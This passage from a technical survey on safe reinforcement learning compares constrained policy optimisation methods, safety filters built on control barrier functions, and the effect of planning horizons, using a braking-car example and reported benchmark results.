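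CPO avoids the oscillation on the two-route problem, where the short route costs 40, the long route costs nothing and the limit is 25. With δ = 0.01, a car that takes the short route 50% of the time moves to 57% and then to 62.5%, where it stays. Its cost rises from 20 to 22.8 and then to 25. The prediction is exact here because the car chooses its route at the start, so changing the policy doesn't affect the state in which it chooses.

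If the car starts at 80%, with a cost of 32, one update cannot bring the cost down to the limit. Two recovery steps lower it to 29.7 and then 27.3, and the third update reaches the limit of 25. Recovery shortens a violation but cannot undo it, since the car exceeds the limit until the third update.

### What the bound guarantees

The paper's worst-case bound on the cost after an update is:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

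Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The bound applies to discounted cost and assumes that the original problem, before the linear approximations, has a solution and that the algorithm finds it. It therefore doesn't cover recovery steps or sampling errors.

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted excess is 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400, while a typical limit is 25. If the cost per step is at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. The paper's experiments used γ = 0.995 and limits between 0.1 and 10, which gives a permitted excess of about 5,600 by the same calculation. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 with γ = 0.99 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, one two-millionth of the usual setting.

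The theorem still helps justify the method. It shows that the error vanishes as the steps shrink and can grow with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). It also shows that limiting the average divergence over visited states is enough, so an algorithm can estimate that average from samples instead of checking every state, which it can't do. For small updates, the actual error is usually far below the bound. ε also shrinks when the policy changes less, because the average advantage of the old policy's actions is zero in every state. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the predicted and true returns agree in both value and gradient at the current policy.

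The CPO paper also derives an update that does guarantee that the cost stays within the limit, by adding a margin for prediction error to the predicted cost. With a discount factor near 1, the margin is so large that the policy hardly changes, so CPO leaves the margin out.

The evidence for CPO's safety is therefore mostly experimental. In the original tests, simulated robots ran in circles or collected apples among bombs, and CPO kept the constrained cost close to its limit. With a multiplier method that used the same trust region, the cost spiked on one task after a four-legged robot learned to run at around iteration 350. In most of these tests, the cost included the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, which served as an early warning. The car at 10 m/s takes exactly 20 steps to stop, so a warning 5 steps ahead would come too late to prevent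 a crash.

### Projecting back to the limit

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits each policy update in two. The algorithm first takes the best step for reward within the trust region, ignoring cost. If the result breaks the linear cost limit, it then moves to the nearest policy that meets the limit. PCPO needs neither a line search nor a separate recovery rule.

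When the current policy is within its limit, PCPO has the same worst-case bound as CPO. After a violation, the two methods differ. From 80% on the short route, PCPO's reward step raises the figure to about 86%, and the projection then lowers it to 62.5%, all in one update where CPO needed three. That move is far larger than the trust region allows. Yang and colleagues show that the worst-case bound grows with the violation, and in this example it is more than three times as large. The long jump does no harm here because the two-route problem is linear, but in a neural network a linear model can be badly wrong that far from the current policy.

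The original PCPO paper reported 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods, averaged over four tasks. A later comparison in *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) is less favourable. With a cost limit of 25, PCPO had a return of 1,729 against CPO's 3,056 on a four-legged running task, and 4,706 against 6,213 on a humanoid task. Both methods stayed within the limit on both tasks, so PCPO's lower returns were not necessary to meet it.

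*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) keeps the two stages but carries them out by ordinary gradient descent. Its algorithm, CUP, therefore avoids the linear and quadratic approximations and the matrix H, which takes a lot of computation to work with in a large network.

### First-order and penalty versions

FOCOPS, short for First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space, also avoids H. It first finds the best update under the assumption that the policy can be any probability distribution. This update multiplies the old probability of each action by exp((A_R − λA_C)/κ), where A_R and A_C are the action's reward and cost advantages, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Actions with high reward and low cost become more likely. FOCOPS then trains the network by gradient descent to imitate this ideal policy. The network may not be able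 to match it, so the trained policy can break a limit that the ideal one meets.

P3O, the penalty method from *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, subtracts a penalty on the predicted excess cost from the objective, without a separate projection. It discourages large changes by clipping, so once the probability of an action has changed by a set proportion, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. Belouadah and colleagues object that the penalty factor has to be large, which also amplifies errors in the estimated gradients.

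Their own algorithm, CSPO, combines a multiplier with a penalty that depends on how steeply the cost responds to the policy. The penalty divides the excess over the cost limit by the squared length of the cost gradient, so the correction changes the policy more when the cost responds weakly. In the two-route example, the cost changes by 40 as p goes from 0 to 1, so an excess of 7 requires a change of 7/40 in p. A setting α determines what fraction of that change the algorithm aims for. The correction disappears once the policy is within the limit.

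They compared twelve algorithms on nine tasks, with five training runs each. These are the results on the four navigation tasks, where the cost limit was 25:

| Task | CPO | Multiplier method (PPO-Lag) | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | return 0.85, cost 33.3 | return 0.52, cost 25.8 | return 0.70, cost 23.4 |
| CarGoal | return 26.7, cost 27.4 | return 27.7, cost 26.8 | return 27.1, cost 24.0 |
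| PointButton | return 7.0, cost 25.0 | return 9.1, cost 24.1 | return 10.2, cost 24.4 |
| PointGoal | return 22.6, cost 26.9 | return 21.8, cost 22.0 | return 23.8, cost 23.7 |

CPO exceeded the cost limit on three tasks and barely met it on the fourth. FOCOPS had costs of about 31 on both CarGoal and PointGoal. C-TRPO, a newer trust-region method, adds a barrier meant to keep unsafe policies out of the trust region, but its costs were between 28 and 35 on three of the four tasks. In practice, predicting the cost before an update has not been more reliable than adjusting a penalty afterwards.

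CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, but it wasn't always the best choice. On HalfCheetah, a running task, its return was 2,008, while FOCOPS had 2,871 at a cost of 20.3. Belouadah and colleagues used a different α for each family of tasks, 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for running. They propose a rule that sets α from the size of the violation, but they didn't use it for the main results.

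### Limiting the worst step of a run

All of these algorithms limit a total cost. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adapts the trust-region approach to limit the highest cost of any single step. Solving a separate constraint for each step would take too much computation, so the paper's algorithm, SCPO, tracks the highest step cost so far and counts only the increases. If the costs of four steps are 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the increases are 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0, which add up to the maximum, 0.5. Because the maximum is now expressed as a sum, the methods for limiting expected sums apply.

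If a contact has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the maximum cost is 1 in any run with a contact, so its expected value is the probability of at least one contact. By that measure, the pinned policy, which has one bad run in 40, is safer than the grazing policy. SCPO therefore suits hazards where the first contact causes the harm. If the cost is graded, such as the depth of intrusion into a hazard, SCPO limits the expected maximum depth in a run.

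Unlike CPO, SCPO includes a margin for prediction error in the constraint, so in theory the new policy stays within the limit. For runs of 1,000 steps and δ = 0.01, this margin is about 141ε, where ε now measures the advantage in the new charges. But Zhao and colleagues set the limit to zero in their experiments. The current maximum and the margin can't be negative, so their sum is never below the limit, and the line search then accepts any update that doesn't raise the estimated maximum. The near-zero costs they report are therefore better read as an experimental finding than as a consequence of the theorem.

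SCPO performed well in experiments. When a four-legged and a two-legged robot each had to reach a goal among eight hazards, SCPO brought the cost close to zero for both, while CPO, PCPO and a multiplier method did not. On a humanoid task, SCPO had the lowest cost per step, but its total cost per run was higher than that of several other methods because its detours made the runs longer.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only in expectation, so violations can still happen in use. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) instead limits a high-probability upper bound on the maximum cost.

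Neither algorithm prevents violations while the agent is still learning. In *Learn With Imagination*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) combined SCPO with a safety filter, which replaces unsafe actions before the robot carries them out. Because the filter also keeps the agent from experiencing the consequences of those actions, they added an "imaginary cost", the difference in danger between the proposed action and the corrected one. Their robots had no violations during training. When tested without the filter for 10,000 steps at the end of each training epoch, the robots also had near-zero cost. The filter's safety proof assumes an exact model of the robot's motion and at most one dangerous obstacle at a time.

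### Normalising reward and cost separately

Most of these algorithms train extra networks, called critics, to estimate advantages. Training critics for large language models takes a lot of compute, so many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

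Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, added cost limits with multipliers and found that it matters whether the algorithm normalises the reward and costs separately before combining them or combines them first and normalises the total. Suppose reward and cost both have a weight of 0.5, but within a group the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the cost, which records a rare violation, has one of 0.1. Combining them first gives the reward five times as much influence on the update as the cost, whereas normalising them first gives them equal influence. When the algorithm combines first, changing one multiplier also changes the common divisor, and therefore the strength of every other term.

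Normalising first also has a drawback, which Girgis and colleagues partly concede, in that the algorithm no longer optimises the original Lagrangian. In that Lagrangian, λ weights each unit of cost, so a rare violation is supposed to count for less than a frequent one. After separate normalisation, λ weights each standard deviation instead, and the standard deviation differs from group to group. The argument for the method is that it trains better.

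Their main test used a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan driving routes. The reward covered progress and comfort, among other things. Three constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and keep to the correct direction of travel, each in 99% of scenes. On real scenes the results were:

| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
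|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Rewards combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Advantages combined | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| Multiplier method with a critic | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 |

Combining advantages gave the best overall score, mainly because the car left the drivable area less often, though it also made less progress. None of the methods met the 99% targets for collisions and drivable area. The method with a critic came much closer to the collision target, and collisions are arguably more serious than leaving the drivable area.

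On school mathematics problems, Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and treated correctness as a constraint. A model with 7 billion parameters answered 88.7% of problems correctly when trained by combining advantages and 73.1% when trained by combining rewards. The multiplier method with a critic reached 89.1%, so for that model, combining advantages saved computation but did not improve accuracy over the multiplier method.

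### Reusing stored experience

CPO and similar methods discard their data after each update because their predictions depend on the states that the current policy visits. Off-policy algorithms keep earlier experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly, so they need fewer steps in the environment. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) developed a constraint for these algorithms. The agent still gathers its own data during training, rather than learning from a fixed set of recordings.

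For each stored state, the method takes the action the policy proposes and generates 15 or 63 random variations of it. A critic predicts the future cost of each variation, and the robot never executes them during the update. If the predicted cost exceeds the limit and a nearby variation would reduce the excess by enough to justify the change, the update pulls the policy towards that variation. A second multiplier sets the strength of the pull. It grows whenever the method finds a safer variation and, unlike an ordinary multiplier, never shrinks, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy drifts back over the limit.

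Liu and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25, using 500 evaluation runs per algorithm, 100 for each of five trained policies. The largest gain was on a two-legged walking task, where the return rose from 921 with an ordinary multiplier to 2,831 with the new constraint, and the cost fell from 27.1 to 1.5. On CarGoal1, a navigation task, the cost fell from 25.9 to 13.0, but the return also fell, from 34.8 to 31.8.

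Leaving half the allowance unused suggests that the method is too cautious. One likely cause is that it compares the predicted cost from each individual state with a limit that applies to an average. The multiplier never shrinks, which probably adds to the caution. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 5, one version had a return of 18.7 at a cost of 1.8, while an ordinary multiplier method stayed within the limit at a cost of 4.1 and had a return of 22.7.

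CPO did much worse with the same amount of experience. Its return on PointGoal1 was 7.1, compared with 25.6 for the method that reuses data under the cost limit of 25. Liu and colleagues note that CPO's learning curves were still rising on several tasks. The comparison shows that reusing data reduces the experience needed, but not which method would be better after longer training.

### Hazards missing from the data

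The guarantees for these updates apply only to expected cost in the environment that produced the data. If no vehicle ever stops in the car's lane during training, the measured cost is zero and so is its gradient. CPO then behaves like an algorithm with no constraint, and it may raise the car's speed until the car can no longer stop within the distance it can see. Its bound still holds because the cost in the training environment is still zero, but it gives no information about the cost on a road with a parked lorry.

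A hazard can also exist in the training environment but be missing from a batch. If it appears on average once in 100,000 steps, a batch of 50,000 steps has about a 61% chance of not containing it. The update then does not account for the hazard, unless a critic has retained information about it from earlier batches.

Girgis and colleagues restrict their method to environments with a fixed distribution, but the second stage of their driving test uses synthetic scenes in which the car has to correct its course. In that stage, the share of scenes without an at-fault collision fell from 95.7% to 85.3% for their method, and from 98.6% to 89.5% for the multiplier method with a critic. Part of the drop reflects harder scenes, since the share for a rule-based planner with privileged information also fell, from 94.4% to 88.1%. Both learned methods dropped more than the planner, even though training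 had pushed them towards 99% on the original distribution.

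## Safety filters that correct an action before it is carried out

A safety filter predicts the effect of each action the policy proposes at run time, and changes the action before it is carried out if it would make a violation unavoidable. Multipliers and trust regions shape the policy only during training, so they can't stop a trained policy from choosing a bad action in a situation that training rarely covered. The filter's guarantee depends on its predictions rather than on what the policy has learned, and it applies to every step instead of an average over runs. The filter can also run during training to prevent violations while the agent learns.

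### Three forms of correction

Suppose the car is doing 10 m/s with a parked lorry 10.5 m ahead. It can still stop, since it needs 10 m. If it coasts for the next 0.1 s, though, the gap shrinks to 9.5 m and a crash becomes unavoidable. To stay safe, the car has to brake at about 2.5 m/s² or more during this step, but the policy proposes only 1 m/s². Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three forms of correction:

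- Masking restricts the policy to safe actions before it chooses. If the actions form a list, the mask sets the probability of each unsafe one to zero. If they form a continuous range, the mask can rescale it. Squeezing the range from 0 to 5 m/s² into the range from 2.5 to 5 turns the policy's 1 m/s² into 3.
- Replacement swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action that need not resemble it. This could be full braking by a failsafe controller, or a random value between 2.5 and 5.
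- Projection picks the safe action closest to the proposal, which is 2.5 m/s².

Projection changes the current action the least, but it leaves the car barely safe, so the car will have to brake almost fully at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues saw this problem in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left the agent with hardly any safe actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the shield, an early kind of filter, to reinforcement learning in 2018. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "never" and "until", and software converts the rule into a checker for actions. In the 2018 version, the agent ranked several actions and the shield carried out the highest-ranked safe one. The time to build the checker grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method suits small problems with finitely many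 states.

### Which form works best?

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three forms on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. No filtered agent broke the safety constraint, while the unfiltered agents still did so after their learning had converged. On the drone task, replacement with random safe actions gave the highest average reward and the fewest interventions. Subtracting a penalty from the reward at each intervention improved both replacement and projection. They advised against projection unless the designer already has a suitable formulation, because small numerical errors often left its optimisation problem without a solution.

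Masking had a handicap in that comparison. The only version available for continuous actions required the safe set to be a box centred in the full range of actions. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, developed masks for more general convex shapes and compared them with random replacement. These are the average returns over ten training runs:

| Task | Share of actions allowed | Neither | Replacement | Best mask |
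|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal around an obstacle | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | 18.6 |
| Quadrotor, two dimensions | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Quadrotor, three dimensions | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Two-legged walker | about 8% | 1.2 | 235 | 1,942 |

Masks did far better on two tasks and about equally well on the quadrotors, so the 2022 ranking no longer holds in general. From the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues infer that masks do better when the share of allowed actions is not too small. The walker doesn't fit this pattern, but its constraint is a cap on motor power that is the same in every state. Stolz and colleagues also left out the failsafe controller with a penalty, which was among the best methods in the earlier benchmark. Replacement also has a practical advantage because it needs only one safe action, whereas a mask needs the whole safe set. They concede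 that this set can be very difficult to compute when it changes from state to state.

Projection makes learning harder because it can map different proposed actions to the same safe action, a problem that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. In the car example, projection turns every proposal below 2.5 m/s² into 2.5, so proposals of 0 and 2.4 earn the same return, and the agent gets no signal that 2.4 was nearly right.

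A filter's effect depends on where the designer puts it. It can be part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, or the last layer of the policy network, with gradients computed through it. In the second case, the gradient vanishes in the direction of the correction. With an algorithm that learns deterministic policies, putting the filter in the environment worked clearly better on three of four tasks. Adding penalties for corrections made the filter in the policy network perform as well or better, but took 3 to 12 times the computing time. Markgraf and colleagues proved that the two placements are equivalent for a common class of algorithms with stochastic policies.

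### The control barrier function condition

All three forms need a test for safe actions. A control barrier function, h, supplies one by giving each state a number that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, used the condition

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant (they also allow other increasing functions of h). Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If h falls as fast as the condition allows, it decays exponentially and never reaches zero. Ames and colleagues point out that an older rule, under which h could never decrease, was too strict inside the safe set. It would forbid the car to approach the lorry at all.

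For an agent that acts in steps, the condition becomes h(next) ≥ ρ·h(now), with ρ between 0 and 1. If α is 1 per second and a step lasts 0.1 s, ρ is about 0.9. The filter usually works by projection: of the actions that meet the condition, it selects the one closest to the proposed action. This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

### Why distance is a poor barrier for a car

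The obvious choice of h for the car is the distance D to the lorry. Since D shrinks at the car's speed v, the condition becomes

v ≤ αD

which is a speed limit that tightens as the car approaches. To stay at the limit, the car has to slow down at a rate of αv.

With α = 1 per second, a car doing 10 m/s reaches the limit 10 m from the lorry. The filter then requires a deceleration of 10 m/s², twice what the brakes can give. Full braking from exactly 10 m would stop the car just as it touches the lorry, but the filter checks only every 0.1 s. A car 10.4 m away at one check is within the limit, but by the next check it is 9.4 m away, and even with full braking it hits the lorry at about 2.4 m/s.

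With α = 0.5, the filter first acts at 20 m and requires braking at 5 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver, then less as the car slows. But this value only works up to 10 m/s, since at 20 m/s the filter would again require 10 m/s². At low speeds it is much too cautious. When the lorry is 2 m away, the filter limits the car to 1 m/s, although the brakes could stop the car within that distance from about 4.5 m/s.

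The problem is that braking doesn't appear in the condition, because the brakes affect the distance only by changing the speed. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls such a function a second-order barrier. In its car-following example, the paper reports that whether the filter can find a permissible action depends heavily on the filter's parameters, and that adjusting them while driving can help.

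### A barrier that includes stopping distance

A better barrier subtracts the distance that the car needs to stop:

h = D − v²/10

If the car brakes at b m/s², D changes at a rate of −v and v²/10 at a rate of −vb/5, so h changes at a rate of −v(1 − b/5). Putting this into the condition and solving for b gives:

b ≥ 5(1 − αh/v)

At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and the filter requires full braking, 5 m/s². Inside the set it requires less, so the brakes can always meet the requirement. The constant α now affects only how early the filter intervenes. With α = 1 and a speed of 10 m/s, it starts to require braking at 20 m. If the car is still travelling at 10 m/s at 15 m, the filter requires 2.5 m/s². If the car instead brakes only as much as the filter requires from 20 m onwards, its deceleration rises gradually to about 3.7 m/s² and then falls.

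The barrier works because its safe set contains only states from which the car can still stop. This set is the viability kernel from the car example in the first section. Finding it takes one line of algebra for a car on a straight road, but is much harder for vehicles that steer and interact. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports simulations in which connected vehicles still collided when their filters used a one-step barrier condition, and only filters with a backup manoeuvre prevented all collisions.

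### When a policy trains without its filter

Adding a filter to a trained policy can keep it safe but make it perform badly. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes chattering, in which the policy repeatedly chooses actions that would cross a limit and the filter overrides them, so the machine moves in jerks. In the paper's experiments with a small drone, a policy trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was added.

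The combination of policy and filter can also get stuck. If the car's policy steers straight at the parked lorry, the filter stops the car behind it, and the car may stay there even though the next lane is free. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, list endless cycles and unwanted resting points like this one among the side effects of barrier filters. They removed stable resting points in obstacle-avoidance simulations by tuning the controller and the filter together, but their method covers only linear systems.

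Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend three changes to training:

1. Pass every action through the filter during training.
2. Subtract a penalty that grows with the size of each correction.
3. Start each episode in a state from which the filter can keep the system safe.

With these changes, the drone policy had no violations during training, learned from less experience, and chattered less.

Despite a common worry, a filter in training need not limit what the agent can achieve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter doesn't. Such a filter changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. Every safe policy therefore passes through it unchanged, so the best policy in the filtered environment gets as much reward as the best safe policy would without a filter.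 The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists and that the dynamics don't change over time. The distance barrier with α = 0.5 is far from perfect, because it forbids many speeds from which the car could stop.

Oh and colleagues also tested approximate filters on two navigation tasks, with five training runs per method. A filter that simulated a fallback manoeuvre before approving each action had no violations, and one that relied on a learned estimate of safety had a few. In both cases the final return matched or exceeded that of CPO and an unfiltered agent.

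### CBF-RL

These results assume that the filter stays on after training. Removing it may cause problems if the agent has come to depend on it. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tried to train a policy that could work without the filter, since a humanoid robot has little computing power to spare and its sensors are noisy. They combined a barrier filter with an extra reward term during training.

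In the navigation task, the robot chooses its velocity directly, and h is its distance from the nearest obstacle or wall. Suppose the robot is 1 m from an obstacle, moving towards it at 1.5 m/s and sideways at 0.5 m/s, and α is 1 per second. The filter cuts the approach speed to 1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. Because there is only one condition to meet, a short formula gives the correction without optimisation.

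The reward term has two parts. The first is the amount by which the proposal broke the condition, here −0.5. The second depends on the size of the correction and lies between 0 and −1; with the paper's settings, it is −0.63 here. The agent thus learns to propose actions that the filter would not correct. Sun and colleagues' "imaginary cost" has a similar purpose.

The table gives success rates in 1,000 random test environments:

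| Used in training | Filter on in test | Filter off in test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When tested without the filter, the agent that had trained with the filter alone did worse than an agent that had never had one, which is strong evidence that it had come to depend on the filter. The reward term accounts for most of the success without a filter. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, too little to mean much over 1,000 tests. The gap widened to 4.1 points (91.7% against 87.6%) when random disturbances affected the robot's motion. The filter also prevented violations during training and sped up learning.

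Yang, Werner and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed at them. It also climbed stairs by sensing the motion of its joints, without seeing the steps. Some of the steps were 0.3 m high, and a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled on these. The results were demonstrations, and no success rates were reported.

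To avoid obstacles, the humanoid used only its distance from them as the barrier. This is more reasonable for a walking robot than for a car at 10 m/s, because a slow walker can change its velocity almost at once. A policy without its filter has no safety guarantee, and switching the filter off in the simulated task raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

### The need for a model and a visible hazard

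The main objection to filters is that their designers must know in advance much of what reinforcement learning is supposed to discover. Krasowski and colleagues concede that their methods require a model that covers all safety-relevant behaviour of the system and its surroundings, and a perception system that measures the state within known error bounds. The car's stopping-distance barrier, for example, is calculated for a braking deceleration of 5 m/s². If a wet road reduces this to 3 m/s², the car needs 16.7 m to stop from 10 m/s, and the filter would let it get far too close before braking.

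In *LACART*, Lopes, Shivam and Paiva (2026) report testing their barrier filter on a miniature car. The car usually avoided obstacles but sometimes hit the edge of the track, which they attribute to steering limits and delays. The position data reached the filter 62 milliseconds late on average. A full-sized car moving at 10 m/s travels 0.62 m in that time.

Learning the model from data helps only if the data resemble what the policy will do. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, added a safety margin for model error and calibrated it on data from one policy. On the policies that reinforcement learning then produced, the margin covered the error in as few as 3% of cases. When they collected the data with deliberately varied control inputs, coverage on drone tasks rose to 88–96%.

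Testing the policy and filter together on fresh episodes gives a statistical bound on the chance of an unsafe episode. The bound holds even if the model is wrong, but it applies only to the kind of episodes tested, so it is weaker than a proof for every state. In these tests, 114 of 120 policies passed with a filter added after training, compared with 78 without one.

Another approach is to learn the filter itself. *FAITH* (2026) trains a safety critic, a backup policy and a filter alongside the task policy, for systems too complex for a hand-made barrier. It stores old unsafe experience so that the filter doesn't forget it as the policy improves, a remedy similar to the separate store in *Hazard Compression*. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses a learned filter, and keeps it on during and after training so that the task policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. Learned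 filters don't need equations, but they still need examples, and the violations in Oh and colleagues' tests show that a learned estimate of safety can be wrong.

A filter must also detect the hazard. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, built one that needs only an ordinary camera and the robot's speed. They ran a barrier filter with access to the positions of obstacles and people in a simulated copy of the robot's surroundings, and trained a neural network to reproduce its corrections from three camera images. The barrier filter ignored anyone outside those images, because the network could not have learned to react to them. The network reduced collisions in real tests with moving people. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that the margin for uncertain walking speeds is a heuristic, and each new site needs its own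 simulated copy.

Even with a perfect model and perfect sensors, detection can come too late. If the lorry first becomes visible 9 m ahead of a car doing 10 m/s, the stopping-distance barrier is already at −1 m. With α = 1, the filter then requires braking at 5.5 m/s², which is more than the brakes can give.

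## Why a short planning horizon makes corrections late and abrupt

A filter with an exact model of the car still fails if the lorry enters its calculation too late. Planners and learned policies have the same problem. Four separate limits can cause it, and from outside they all look like sudden braking:

- The planning horizon is the number of future steps that a planner, filter or predictor takes into account. A lorry beyond the horizon has no effect on the next action, even if it is in plain view.
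- The discount factor can make a distant crash count for very little, even when the crash is part of the calculation.
- The sensing range is the distance at which the sensors can detect a hazard. A better planner can't react to a lorry hidden behind a bend.
- A cost signal that arrives only on contact doesn't indicate which earlier actions made the contact unavoidable. The agent has to learn from experience how far back the danger began.

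### The point of no return

A correction is too late once the system has passed the point of no return. Roboticists studied this point before reinforcement learning researchers did. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, gave that name to states from which a collision eventually happens whatever the robot does. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, illustrates the idea with a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 m from a wall. With brakes like those of the example car, this vehicle would need about 77 m to stop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* calls states beyond the point of no return "irrecoverable".

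If a car can only brake and the obstacle is stationary, the point of no return lies at the stopping distance, v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the maximum deceleration. For the example car, that is 10 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s. Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance but only doubles the time to stop, from 20 steps to 40. A fixed planning horizon of 20 steps is therefore just long enough at 10 m/s but too short at 20 m/s.

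The car has to act from further away if the obstacle is approaching. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, derives a distance of (v + v_b)²/(2a) for an obstacle approaching at speed v_b. If the lorry rolls towards the car at 5 m/s, the car has to act at 22.5 m, because it must stop and then reverse until it is moving away as fast as the lorry approaches.

Fraichard accepts a planning horizon equal to the robot's stopping time when nothing else moves. With moving objects, he argues, no fixed horizon guarantees safety, because a collision can already be inevitable and still lie arbitrarily far in the future. LaValle gives the example of a small aeroplane that flies into a cave of winding corridors. It may fly on for some time, but if no manoeuvre can get it out again, a crash became inevitable when it entered the cave or even earlier. Being unable to stop in time does not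 always make a collision inevitable, since a robot that can steer may be able to swerve around a small obstacle. LaValle knew of no practical way to determine accurately whether a collision is already inevitable from a given state.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* avoids this difficulty by assuming that once a violation becomes inevitable, it happens within some number of steps, H*. For the car approaching a parked lorry at 10 m/s, H* is 20. A planner with a perfect model and a horizon of at least H* steps can then recognise every irrecoverable state before entering it.

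### The car with four planning horizons

Suppose the planner makes the simplest possible prediction, that the car will keep its present speed for H steps. At 10 m/s the car covers 1 m per step, so the planner detects the lorry when it is H metres away. If the car then brakes at a constant rate to stop just short of the lorry, it needs v²/(2H), or 50/H m/s²:

| Horizon | Lorry detected at | Braking needed | Result |
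|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 40 m | 1.25 m/s² | Stops in 8 s |
| 20 steps | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² | Stops in 4 s |
| 10 steps | 10 m | 5 m/s² | Stops in 2 s, at the limit of the brakes |
| 5 steps | 5 m | 10 m/s² | Hits the lorry at about 7 m/s |

Halving the horizon doubles the braking, up to the car's limit of 5 m/s². In the last row, the car brakes at that limit and still keeps most of its speed.

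These figures assume that the car keeps braking once it has started. A planner that repeats the constant-speed check at every step, and brakes only enough to pass it, must brake harder at first. The check then limits the car's speed to 10D/H at distance D, which is the distance barrier from the discussion of safety filters with α = 10/H. The car must initially brake at 100/H m/s², twice the figure in the table, and then less hard as it slows.

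A more capable planner compares whole sequences of actions, including full braking, which makes it less cautious at the same horizon. With 10 steps, it can find a plan without contact until the lorry is 7.5 m away, the distance the car travels during one second of full braking. The car is then 2.5 m past the last point where it could have stopped in time, and it hits the lorry at 5 m/s. With 20 steps, the planner is safe. With 40 steps, it brakes no more gently than with 20 if its only objectives are to make progress and avoid contact, since the fastest such plan is still to drive at 10 m/s until the lorry is 10 m away and then brake fully.

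Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, found both effects in simulation. Model predictive control plans a sequence of actions over the horizon, carries out the first and then plans again. Their robot was a point with limited acceleration that had to get past a round obstacle, planning in steps of 0.2 s. The only safety rule was to stay outside the obstacle at every planned step, so the rule had no effect until the obstacle came within reach of the horizon. Control effort in the table is the squared acceleration summed over the whole trip:

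| Horizon | Result | Control effort | Computing time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps (1 s) | No valid plan once close to the obstacle | – | – |
| 7 steps (1.4 s) | Reached the goal | 9.10 | 0.033 s |
| 15 steps (3 s) | Reached the goal | 8.54 | 0.048 s |
| 30 steps (6 s) | Reached the goal | 8.53 | 0.062 s |

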